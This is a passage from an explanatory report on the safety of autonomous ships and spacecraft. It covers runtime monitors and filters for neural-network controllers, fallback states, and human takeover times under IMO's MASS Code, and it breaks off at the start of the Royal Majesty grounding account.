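Another argument for deployment is that conventional ships also collide. In 2025, the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch said that significant collisions between merchant vessels showed no sign of decreasing, according to MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026). If an autonomous system would prevent some of these collisions, people would die while the owner waited for perfect evidence. This argument depends on the system being safer, which the owner doesn't yet know. It is stronger for an aid that gives officers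 extra warnings than for software that replaces them.

The strongest objection is that other people bear part of the risk. The crew of a fishing boat have not agreed to take part in a trial, and they may not know that the approaching ship is in one. Owners also have a commercial reason to treat a year without incident as proof of safety and reduce the crew, although by the rule of three it is weak evidence. Supervising officers may become less attentive as the system improves, which would weaken the main protection during the trial.

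Limited deployment seems justified when the crew can realistically correct the system's errors and the owner commits in advance to criteria for stopping the trial. The owner should keep the software fixed during each stage, report interventions to the flag state, and add new operating conditions one at a time. It makes more sense to start with a small cargo ship on a quiet route than with a loaded tanker in a busy strait.

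Spacecraft developers can sometimes follow the same approach. Early experiments with learned controllers have mostly involved pointing satellites, which Hobbs and colleagues consider safer than letting a network control where a satellite goes. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or contact with Earth, but operators can usually manage these risks. Developers can't test a lander's final descent this way, but they can fly its sensors on aircraft and run its software on an earlier mission without letting it control the spacecraft.

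## Keeping the system within safe limits while it runs

No test programme covers every situation a craft will meet, so engineers also restrict what the software can do in operation. The usual method is *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor simple enough to check thoroughly supervises a controller that is too complex for that.

### The Simplex architecture

Most versions follow the *Simplex architecture*, which Grosvenor and colleagues credit to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It repeats four steps, often once a second or faster:

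1. The complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates whether the craft would still be safe after carrying it out.
3. If so, a switching rule passes the command to the engines or thrusters.
4. If not, the switching rule gives control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have tested exhaustively or proved correct.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident. A loaded ship heading for a rock 200 metres away at 15 knots hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller could stop it in time. "Safe" therefore means that the backup could still recover from the craft's next position and speed, so the monitor has to switch earlier if the backup is weaker.

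This approach doesn't require the complex controller to be reliable. Developers can retrain the network without proving the monitor and backup again, provided that the craft hasn't changed. The new network may trigger the backup more often, though, so they still need to test how well the whole system does its job.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to define the safe limits. An explicit monitor uses a formula, such as a maximum speed for each distance. An implicit monitor simulates what would happen next and checks that the craft stays within its limits. Simulation is more practical for a ship near an irregular coast, where nobody could write a single formula for every safe position. However, it takes more computing time and depends on an accurate model of the ship.

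The designers also need a rule for returning control to the network. If the network regains control as soon as the craft is safe, it may steer the craft straight back toward the limit, and control will alternate between the two controllers. To prevent this, designers can require a wider safety margin or a person's approval before the network resumes control.

Runtime assurance can guarantee less at sea than in an empty stretch of space. A monitor can keep a ship slow enough to stop before a charted shoal, but it can't guarantee that the ship will avoid a ferry that suddenly turns towards it. The monitor's limits therefore have to include assumptions about how other vessels behave.

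### A speed limit for docking

Suppose a spacecraft is 50 metres from a docking port and its backup can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared. These are illustrative figures, and the example ignores the small effects of orbital motion. The fastest speed from which the craft can stop in time is:

safe speed = √(2 × braking × distance) = √(2 × 0.01 × 50) = 1.0 metre per second

This assumes that braking starts immediately. If ten seconds pass between the measurement and the start of braking, the craft also covers some distance during the delay:

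speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = distance

For a ten-second delay, this gives a speed limit of about 0.90 metres per second. If the true distance could also be ten metres less than the measured one, the monitor has to use 40 metres, and the limit falls to 0.80 metres per second.

| What the monitor allows for | Safe speed at a measured 50 metres |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 m/s |
| A 10-second delay | 0.90 m/s |
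| The delay and a 10-metre distance error | 0.80 m/s |
| Both, with the network accelerating at 0.01 m/s² during the delay | 0.70 m/s |

The last row matters because the monitor can't assume that a faulty network will hold its speed while the backup takes over.

With a fixed ten-metre error, the safe speed reaches zero when the measured distance is ten metres, so the craft could never dock. It needs a sensor that is more accurate at close range and, for the last metre or so, a separate limit that permits gentle contact.

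The monitor can also fail when its state estimate is wrong. When DART hit its target at 1.5 metres a second, its software estimated that the target was 130 metres away. With the braking assumed in this example, the basic formula allows 1.6 metres a second at that distance, so the monitor would not have intervened. A separate rangefinder that supplies only the monitor would be a better safeguard than a more elaborate formula.

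### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switching monitor accepts a command or replaces it completely. A filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the one that the controller requested. For the docking craft, a filter could start from this safety margin:

margin = 2 × braking × distance − speed²

The craft can stop in time as long as the margin isn't negative. Each second, the craft's movement towards the port reduces the margin, and acceleration reduces it further. Suppose the filter lets the margin shrink by no more than 5% of its current value per second. The algebra then gives a limit on acceleration towards the port:

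maximum acceleration = 0.05 × margin ÷ (2 × speed) − braking

The table shows what happens 50 metres from the port if the network keeps outputting a command to accelerate at 0.01 metres per second squared. The table does not account for delay or distance errors.

| Current speed | Switching monitor | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | Allows the command | Allows the command |
| 0.8 m/s | Allows the command | Cuts the acceleration to about 0.001 |
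| 0.9 m/s | Allows the command | Brakes at about 0.005 |
| 1.0 m/s | Gives control to the backup, which brakes at 0.01 | Brakes at 0.01 |

The filter acts earlier but more gently, so the craft may be able to complete the approach, whereas switching to a backup that can only stop would end the attempt. Hobbs and colleagues add that a filter can enforce many limits at once, while a switching design usually handles only one or a few.

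A filter needs access to low-level commands such as thrust. If a supplier lets the filter change only the waypoints, the filter can't directly limit speed or turning force, and it will tend to intervene when there is no need. An owner who buys the controller and filter from different companies should settle which commands the filter can change before signing either contract.

Two limits can also conflict. For example, braking might require the craft to turn a sensor towards the Sun, and then no available command would satisfy both limits, so a filtered system still needs a backup. A filter can also hide how often the network issues dangerous commands, because the craft keeps moving smoothly. Operators should therefore record the size and frequency of the filter's corrections.

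Developers sometimes also use filters during training to keep trial and error within safe bounds. A network trained this way may depend on the filter. Testing the network in simulation with the filter off would show whether it does.

### Learned controllers flown in space

On 27 May 2025, a US Naval Research Laboratory team used a neural network to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that moves around the International Space Station with electric fans. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, as they describe in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*. The network received the robot's speed, rotation and distance from its goal, and set the force and torque to apply.

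The robot performed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During its first attempt to dock, its position error exceeded a preset threshold, so the software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, and the robot docked successfully even though it had lost its communication signal.

Chapin and colleagues couldn't determine why the first attempt failed, but they suspect the station's movement disrupted the robot's estimate of its position. If so, the network may not have been at fault. The standard controller relied on the same position system, and the switch probably helped because a position error matters less when holding still than when docking. This single intervention is evidence that the switch worked in space, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

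The network was also less accurate than the standard controller in a simulation of undocking from the station. Chapin and colleagues say its advantage is faster development, because they can train a new behaviour in minutes to hours. They acknowledge that learned controllers still lack the verifiable safety guarantees available for traditional ones.

In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report testing a neural network on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite launched in January 2025. The network turned the satellite by changing the speed of its reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite rotates in the opposite direction. A separate "Safety Cage" compared the satellite's telemetry with preset limits. If it detected abnormal behaviour, it would turn off the network and leave the satellite in a safe idle state.

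Early tests ran only while the satellite was in contact with the ground, for up to about 12 minutes at a time. When Djebko and colleagues later ran tests without live supervision, they limited each one to 15 minutes. The time limit is a valuable safeguard because it doesn't depend on the position or attitude estimate. The tests tracked rotation with gyroscopes alone, so the software could measure how far the satellite had turned since the start but not where it was pointing. If the network had turned the solar panels away from the Sun without breaching another limit, the time limit would still have ended the test.

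Hobbs and colleagues tried a different kind of monitor on data from their satellite's flight. Their *watchdog*, BetterNet, uses signals inside the neural network to predict whether the network will meet its requirements. Besides avoiding the Sun, the network had to keep its sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction. The watchdog's prediction began to worsen about 900 seconds into the test, which gave nearly six minutes' warning before the sensor moved outside that limit at about 1,250 seconds.

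But the network was right to turn the sensor away from the Sun, and a system that switched to a backup on this warning alone would have interrupted the manoeuvre. The warning would be more useful for telling operators that the sensor was about to stop observing its target. Hobbs and colleagues have left to a later paper their results for the guardrail, which can change commands, so this flight provides no published evidence of how well it works.

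### Choosing the fallback

Once the monitor has intervened, the craft's safety depends on its fallback state. The designers have four main options.

| Option | When it is suitable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop propulsion | Drifting is harmless and nothing is likely to hit the craft | Grounding, collision or, for a lander, a fall |
| Hold position | The craft has power, suitable thrusters and a reliable position | A false position makes it move |
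| Continue on a simple controller | Stopping is impossible or more dangerous | The controller may not handle traffic or terrain |
| Abort and retreat | The craft has a clear route and enough fuel | It may already be too late to turn back |

A ship that stops its engine soon loses most of its steering, because a rudder needs water flowing past it. A current can then carry the ship onto a shoal. Anchoring works only where the water is shallow enough and the anchor holds. Some ships can hold position with thrusters, but most cargo ships can't do so for long in strong wind.

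Under IMO's MASS Code, the risk assessment may require more than one independent fallback to be available at any time. Anchoring and steering offshore would be a reasonable pair, unless both depend on the same power supply. Designers should also specify how the ship can remain safely in each fallback state and recover from it. A ship can't steer away from the coast indefinitely, because it will eventually meet other traffic or run low on fuel.

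For most satellites, the main fallback is safe mode, and waiting a few days for instructions is usually acceptable. SpaceX's newer satellites make about 46 avoidance manoeuvres a year, so a satellite that can't manoeuvre for three days would miss about 0.4 manoeuvres on average. The danger grows if the satellite stays in safe mode for months.

Safe mode can still ruin a mission if it happens at the wrong time. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto, and lost about three days of observations. For the flyby itself, its engineers had already planned for the probe to try to recover and continue its observations instead of waiting for instructions from Earth. They accepted more risk to the probe because it could not return to Pluto.

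Near another spacecraft, turning off the thrusters may be dangerous. A craft approaching at 0.8 metres a second from 50 metres away will arrive in about a minute if it coasts. Mission planners can choose an approach path on which orbital motion carries the craft away from its target even if every thruster fails. For example, a craft that has come to rest 50 metres directly below a satellite in a 400-kilometre orbit will drift to about 83 metres below it in ten minutes.

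A lander in final descent can't stop its engine and wait, because from 100 metres above the Moon it would hit the ground in about 11 seconds at 18 metres a second. Some landers can abort to orbit early in the descent, but only if they carry enough fuel and a suitable engine. Later in the descent, the backup has to land the craft, for example with a simple controller that keeps it upright and lowers it at a fixed speed. Hobbs and colleagues call a backup like this, which can complete the mission, "reversionary", and one that only avoids a particular danger a "recovery" system.

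The software should therefore check that the backup is ready before a lander begins its descent or a ship enters a channel too narrow to turn in. If a fault is found after that point, there may be no safe option left.

### Drone boats that stopped or started unexpectedly

An inactive craft isn't necessarily safe. In July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another uncrewed boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes the first boat as adrift and the second as approaching at high speed. Neither report explains why the second boat failed to avoid the first.

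Nothing in these reports suggests that a monitor stopped the first boat deliberately, but a monitor that cut its engine would have left it in much the same danger. A boat that stops among fast-moving vessels should alert them at once, and they should be able to avoid it even if they don't receive the alert. At an assumed 30 knots, a boat travels 200 metres in 13 seconds, so even a short communication delay could make the alert useless.

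The other accident happened on 23 June, when a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a harbour. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson says an "inadvertent command" started the uncrewed boat's engine. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical treatment.

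The spokesperson didn't say whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents were due to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the boats' manufacturers declined to comment, so the exact causes remain uncertain. Switching the engine off is not a dependable fallback if a software command can start it again, but a crew could prevent a repeat by physically disconnecting the engine controls before towing, whatever sent the command.

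If every boat in a fleet stops when it loses its link, one failure can leave them all drifting, possibly in a shipping lane. Marine Link (2026) reports that a Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen uncrewed Navy vessels bobbing off California for almost an hour. A second communications provider would help. Designers could also give each boat enough onboard navigation to reach its own separate waiting area, so that they don't all converge.

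### The cost of a cautious monitor

A monitor that never intervenes unnecessarily is probably set too loosely. Suppose a collision would cost $500 million and abandoning a docking attempt costs $500,000. Abandoning the attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 interventions would turn out to be unnecessary, but preventing the one collision would save as much as all 1,000 interventions cost.

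This calculation assumes that intervening is safe. On a busy shipping route, an unnecessary emergency turn can put the ship in the path of another vessel. Designers then have to compare the risk of intervening with the risk of letting the controller continue, because a lower threshold for intervening may cause more accidents than it prevents.

Barma and colleagues' simulated satellite suspends AI processing and other non-essential work when its battery charge falls below 20%, a deliberately conservative limit. This makes sense because the satellite can survive without that work but may not survive a flat battery. A limit that also blocked collision avoidance manoeuvres would be much harder to justify.

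Margins can also accumulate unintentionally. In the docking example, suppose the sensor team doubles the ten-metre error allowance to be safe, and the software team doubles it again. The allowance becomes 40 metres, and the speed limit at a measured distance of 50 metres falls from 0.80 to 0.36 metres a second. If a third team doubles it to 80 metres, the monitor blocks the approach entirely. One engineer should be responsible for the total margin and should know which uncertainties it already covers.

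Unnecessary interventions use time and fuel, which may be scarce on a mission. The Astrobee test had only seven minutes, so a few false alarms could have prevented the team from trying to dock. Hobbs and colleagues favour filters for testing partly because a filter can correct a command and let the test continue. They also warn against using safe mode so readily that it effectively ends the mission.

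Operators may disable a monitor that interrupts them often. Suppose one monitor would prevent 99% of collisions if left on, but operators turn it off a fifth of the time. If the risk is constant, it prevents about 79%. A less sensitive monitor that would prevent 95% and stays on all the time prevents more collisions. The difference would be larger if operators turned off the first monitor in heavy traffic, where it would probably interrupt them most.

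The designers of an automatic system that prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground required it first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. It pulls the aircraft up very late, which is reasonable because a fighter can climb away quickly. A loaded tanker ship responds far more slowly, so its monitor has to intervene earlier and will interrupt some manoeuvres that would have ended safely.

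Owners can reduce the temptation to disable a monitor by replaying its interventions in a simulator and relaxing any limit that is clearly too strict. If operators need to bypass the monitor for maintenance or an emergency, the bypass should cover only the relevant limit and expire automatically, and the owner should record each use. If crews bypass the same limit on most voyages, the owner should correct the limit or stop sending the ship where it can't comply.

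## Arranging human supervision and takeover

A fallback state can keep a ship out of immediate danger, but a person usually has to decide what the ship does next. IMO's MASS Code calls for human oversight however much of the navigation is automatic. The owner has to determine who provides this oversight, where they work and whether they would have time to act.

### What the MASS Code asks of people

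Under the Code, a human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. The master may work aboard or in a remote operations centre, from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

The crew and remote operators who manage autonomous functions should "always be able and prepared to take over". They should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they take control. The software should let them check its output at any time and confirm that it has received their commands.

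An alert should explain the consequences of the situation and go to the operator in charge. Where practicable, each situation should produce only one alert. The master should receive alerts at all times. A critical system should raise an alert when it is about to leave its operational design domain, not only after it has left. The override should be simple to operate, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it overrides.

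Each of these demands is reasonable, but they are harder to meet together. Someone who rarely has to act can't stay equally ready through a long watch. The Code partly accounts for this by calling for owners to design watch duties that keep people attentive. It also calls for operators to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task", which even two experienced officers changing watch can't guarantee.

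An immediate override is compatible with the demand for ample time, because an operator can take control in a second but needs minutes to understand the situation. But an operator who presses the override at once may switch off a working collision avoidance system before knowing where the traffic is. A safer design would keep the software avoiding traffic until the operator gives a steering command.

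A human override is easier to keep independent of the navigation software aboard the ship than ashore. An officer on the bridge can use a switch wired directly to the steering gear, but a remote operator's override has to travel over the communication link. A power failure that disables both the link and the navigation software would disable the remote override too, so the ship needs a way to enter its fallback state that doesn't depend on the link or the software.

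Two provisions seem to contradict each other. The master should be aboard if there are "crew or persons on board". But under the chapter on search and rescue, a ship without a crew should take in survivors and let them talk to the remote centre. If both provisions are read literally, the rescue would put persons aboard without a master. IMO presumably didn't intend to discourage rescues, and a flag state can settle the point when it approves the ship.

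### A time budget for taking over

*Takeover time* is the time from an alert until a person has understood the situation and acted effectively. Whether it is short enough depends on the ship and the encounter.

Suppose two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, closing at 30 knots. The software raises an alert at three nautical miles, 360 seconds before a collision. If the ship needs 180 seconds to turn clear, the operator has 180 seconds to respond. Assume the operator takes 15 seconds to notice the alert, 70 to understand the traffic, 30 to choose a manoeuvre and 15 to command it. That totals 130 seconds and leaves a margin of 50.

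| Situation | Time needed | Margin out of 180 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One alert, fast link | 130 s | 50 s to spare |
| Same alert, link delay of 10 s each way, two requests for another camera view | 190 s | 10 s too late |
| Second ship raises the same alert at the same moment and has to wait | 260 s | 80 s too late |

A satellite link normally adds less than a second, so a ten-second delay would mean congestion or a fault. Such a delay adds ten seconds to the incoming alert, ten to the outgoing command, and 20 to every question the operator asks in between, so an operator on a slow link will be tempted to ask fewer questions.

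The second ship's alert would have to come 440 seconds before the collision, at about 3.7 nautical miles. The software could raise every alert that early, but its predictions are less accurate further ahead because other vessels may turn unexpectedly. Earlier alerts would therefore include more unnecessary ones, making it more likely that two arrive together.

In some encounters, the operator has almost no time to act. If the sensors first detect a stationary boat 200 seconds ahead, as in the earlier lookout example, and the ship takes 180 seconds to turn clear, the operator has 20 seconds to respond. In such cases the software has to begin the manoeuvre itself, and the operator can at best correct it.

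*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes a compromise for the time between the alert and the override. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, either suggests one cautious manoeuvre with a short explanation or suggests nothing. The operator can override it immediately. This might help the operator decide faster, but the operator must also judge whether the suggestion is sound.

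Owners can turn measured takeover times into operating limits. If 95% of trained operators take over within 240 seconds and the turn takes another 180, the ship needs 420 seconds of warning. If its sensors can't support an alert beyond three nautical miles, the closing speed must stay below about 26 knots, so the ship would have to slow to about 11 knots when meeting a 15-knot ship head-on. The owner would then have to recheck the turning time, because ships respond to the rudder differently at low speed. Using the average takeover time would leave too little warning for the many operators who take longer.

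### What people did in a simulated control centre

Few experiments have yet tested takeover from shore. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports one at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology's Shore Control Lab, with 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played video games. Each participant supervised one or three vessels and, after five or 30 minutes of passive monitoring, had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. Only some had a decision support system.

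Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Longer monitoring made them more bored but only slightly affected their performance. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) examines collisions in the same experiment more closely. The simulated vessel was *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim at three knots. In the test, the ferry correctly stopped for one boat, but this left it in the path of a second, which hit it if the participant did nothing. The table gives the share of participants who took over before the collision.

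| Ferries supervised | Warning from the system | 20 seconds available | 60 seconds available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Three | No | 0% | 100% |

The bottom row matters most for the Code, because software that doesn't detect its own failure raises no alert. Without an alert, participants had to spot the danger themselves while watching three ferries, and nobody who had only 20 seconds did so in time.

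Participants who took over in time did not always take over well. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still further away than the combined length of boat and ferry, about 15 metres. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of an adequate takeover at 69% with a minute available and 20% with 20 seconds. The ferry collided before the participant took control in ten sessions, and afterwards in three more.

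The 32 participants were spread over eight combinations, an average of four each, so "75%" may mean three people out of four. Even if 16 out of 16 succeeded with a minute available, that would show only that the success rate is above 83%, with 95% confidence. The three-ferry condition also had heavier traffic, with 15 boats instead of fewer than ten, so part of the difference may be due to traffic rather than the number of ferries.

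An operator can also do less with a minute on a container ship, which would keep moving towards the danger long after the operator had made the right decision.

The result for gamers comes from one simple encounter handled with a joystick, which required little knowledge of the collision regulations and none of how a loaded ship behaves in wind, so it is weak support for hiring cheaper staff. Under the Code, remote operators should be qualified to at least the standard of STCW, the international convention on training seafarers, with extra training in remote operation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* argues that certification should depend on demonstrated competence and not just on completing a course. It recommends simulator tests with degraded sensors, delayed links, several vessels and emergency handovers, the conditions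 in which operators are most likely to exceed the time budget.

Few studies report takeover times in seconds. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites early results from Shyshova and colleagues (2024) suggesting that operators of highly automated inland vessels need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. This is a minimum, so an owner can't use it as a planning figure.

### How long captains take

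Some owners may keep a small crew aboard who rest until the system calls them, as engineers already do on ships with unattended engine rooms. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues estimated how long taking control might take by surveying 47 master mariners about times when a junior officer had called them to the bridge.

The captains said they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency. In the head-on example, where the operator has 180 seconds, the average captain would have about six seconds left to decide and act. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes, and the longest time reported was ten minutes. More experienced captains didn't report shorter times.

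The captains usually had more time than this example allows. They estimated that in their most stressful calls they had 8.1 minutes before it would be too late. These estimates come from memory, may flatter the captains, and include the walk to the bridge. Remote operators at their desks would not have to make that walk, but they would still need time to understand the traffic.

The survey's most useful finding for designers may be that, at handover, captains considered the officer's briefing effective more often than the bridge alarms (in 27 and 18, respectively, of the 37 most stressful calls they rated). An officer can say that a fishing boat has been behaving oddly for ten minutes, which no standard alarm conveys. On a ship with nobody on watch, the captain would have only the alarms. Designers could at least have the system record its recent manoeuvres and main uncertainties in a form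 that someone taking over can read in a few seconds.

### One ship per operator or several

Remote centres save the most money when one person watches several ships. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects this arrangement on ocean passages, where operators will seldom have to intervene. He warns that they may therefore lose their skills and their feel for the ship.

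The Code sets no maximum number of ships that can be supervised at once. Each ship should keep its own safe manning document, and a centre that runs several ships needs a master plan for its watches, approved by every flag state that issued one of those documents. The operator's display should sort alerts by ship and let a colleague take over alerts from some of the ships. The Code also does not limit each master to one ship. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, which predates the Code's final text, expects that individual masters may oversee more than one.

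The number of overlapping alerts grows faster than the number of ships. Assume each ship needs help once every 20 hours and occupies the operator for 15 minutes.

| Ships per operator position | Alerts a year | Chance that another ship calls during an alert | Overlaps a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 438 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 1,314 | 2.5% | About 32 |
| 6 | 2,628 | 6% | About 160 |
| 10 | 4,380 | 11% | About 470 |

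Doubling the fleet from three ships to six produces five times as many overlaps between alerts. Most overlaps would be harmless, since few alerts are as urgent as the one in the head-on example, but the owner has to know how many are harmless.

The calculation also assumes that ships call independently. Fog over one strait, a satellite outage or a faulty software update could make all ten call at once, and no single operator could cope. The Code treats an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship as an alarm, which should alert staff but doesn't add operators. A centre could keep a spare qualified operator on each watch. Ships need fallback states that last until operators can deal with them in turn when a fault affects the whole fleet.

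Researchers can't yet say how many ships are too many for one operator to monitor. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis from Leiden University, notes the lack of experiments on this question. Its own experiment, which divided 13 people among groups watching one, three or six vessels, was too small to set a limit.

A fixed ratio of ships to operators probably makes little sense. In mid-ocean, one operator might reasonably watch several ships, because traffic is sparse and modern sensors usually detect large vessels well in advance. During a port approach, the same operator should watch only one ship. Owners could write this into the concept of operations, with a rule that a ship may not enter busy water until an operator is free to watch only that ship.

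### Aboard or ashore

An officer aboard can look out of the window, feel the ship slow down, repair a jammed sensor and steer without a satellite link. A shore centre can bring in a specialist within minutes and let operators sleep at home. For a crowded coastal route, the safest arrangement is probably an alert officer on the bridge, advised by the shore centre, though this saves the least money.

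Sharing the work creates a risk that each side will think the other is in control. Under the Code, people should not be able to control the ship from two places at once, and both the ship and the centre should clearly show who has control. The crew and the remote operators should also practise emergencies together, including a transfer of control halfway through an avoidance manoeuvre, when the person taking over has the least time to catch up.

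Keeping the supervisor attentive is a problem in either place. Many ships already have an alarm that sounds unless the officer presses a button every few minutes. The alarm can show that someone is awake, but a person can press a button without looking at the radar. Cheng and colleagues draw on research with automated cars to suggest that suitable side activities could keep operators alert, but they didn't test any.

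Tasks that require the operator to examine the traffic seem more promising. For example, the display could prompt the operator every 15 minutes to pick the vessel that poses the greatest risk, then show the software's answer. Any disagreement would be informative, whether the operator or the software was right. The task must disappear as soon as a real alert arrives. An owner should test it over full watches, because the Norwegian experiment's 30 minutes of monitoring reveal little about how operators would perform in the fourth hour of a night watch.

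Operators also need regular practice at steering, since a person who takes over only in emergencies will be out of practice when one happens. An owner could schedule manual control in quiet water and simulator sessions for dangerous encounters.

### Supervision at a distance of millions of kilometres

Perseverance's descent to Mars took seven minutes, and signals took eleven minutes each way. If a fault had occurred at the start of the descent, even an instant reply from Earth would have arrived 15 minutes after touchdown, so no staffing arrangement could have helped.

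People supervise a Mars landing by approving plans beforehand and examining data afterwards. They choose the site, set the software's limits and rehearse failures in simulation. During the approach, they can still correct the trajectory and update some settings. For ispace's first lunar lander, people may have had their last good opportunity for control long before the descent, when the company changed the landing site.

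Communication delay matters only relative to the time available to respond. A halted Mars rover can wait a day for instructions. The round-trip delay to a lander near the Moon is only about 2.6 seconds, but a lander descending at 30 metres a second would fall 78 metres in that time. Controllers on Earth might order an early abort, but they could not steer the lander around a boulder.

Docking with a crew aboard is much better suited to human takeover. The final approach is slow. At 0.1 metres a second, a capsule takes more than three minutes to cover the last 20 metres. The astronauts have trained for this manoeuvre, watch little else during it, and can often back away if they are unsure. In December 2015, when a Soyuz capsule's automatic docking at the International Space Station failed, commander Yuri Malenchenko took control, moved the capsule back and docked it by hand.

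An operator who is close by still needs good information. During a test in June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev steered an uncrewed cargo ship towards the Mir space station by television from inside the station. The radar that normally supplied distance and speed was off, so he had to judge both largely from the image. The cargo ship hit the station and punctured one of its modules. Russian officials quickly blamed the crew.

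### Responsibility without effective control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in Elish's analogy the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

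A remote master could easily end up in this position. Suppose the master is responsible for six ships, receives two alerts at once and has 50 seconds left to respond to the second. The investigators would find a named person who had the means to intervene and didn't. They might give less attention to the manager who assigned six ships to one desk, or to the developer who chose an alert distance of three miles.

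The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a real but imperfect example, because the safety driver had some control and failed to use it. She had been watching a video on her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and federal investigators criticised its safety practices. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

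The case for one accountable master is still strong. In an emergency, someone has to decide without first consulting the owner, the software supplier and the shore centre. If they shared responsibility, each could reasonably assume another was dealing with the problem. Coastguards and other ships need to know whom to call. A master who expects to answer for an accident also has good reason to refuse an unsafe voyage.

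That argument works only if the master can refuse in practice. Gunhild Sætren, a safety researcher quoted in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, says that human control is "not just a symbolic emergency button" but also requires authority, awareness of the situation and time. IMO preserves the master's overriding authority in the Code, and asks the companies that develop, deploy or operate the software to set up ways to hold themselves accountable. IMO doesn't say how a court should divide the blame, which remains a matter for national law.

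Owners can secure the master's authority by putting it in writing. The master should be able to refuse an additional ship, order any ship to slow down, and keep it out of busy water until another operator is available, without first having to justify the cost. After an accident, investigators should compare the time the operator had with the time needed before judging the operator. If the alert left 180 seconds and trained operators need 240, the last people with effective control were those who approved the arrangement.

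## How trust becomes too high or too low, and how to correct it

An officer can have the authority, information and time to overrule navigation software and still follow it onto a shoal. Another officer may silence an alarm that would have prevented a collision. The first relies on the system more than its performance at that moment justifies, and the second relies on it too little.

### Trust and reliance

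*Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot engaged. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching a system on. A busy officer may follow advice they distrust because they have no time to work out an alternative. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe what people do to measure reliance.

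Trust should match what the system can do. It should also change enough when the system's capability changes, which Lee and See call *resolution*. If a camera system detects 99% of vessels in clear weather and 80% in fog, an officer who expects 98% and 95% trusts it less in fog, but not by nearly enough. Trust should also be specific to a function and a moment. For example, an officer should not trust the software that identifies fishing boats just because the autopilot steers well.

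People base their trust in a system on how it has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. Officers usually know most about how it has performed, but unless they also know how it works, they can't tell which new conditions would make it perform differently.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance *misuse* and neglect of a useful system *disuse*. They use *abuse* for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. A shipowner who removes the lookout because a camera system did well in trials, and leaves one officer to supervise it all night, might be committing abuse even if the camera works as advertised.

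Hiring officers who are sceptical of automation may not help. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of automation failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. One experiment can't establish that, but the result is a reason not to select watchkeepers for self-reported scepticism.

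### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable connection to the GPS antenna separated enough at 12:52 to interrupt the signal. Reception returned briefly, then stopped for good at about 13:12.

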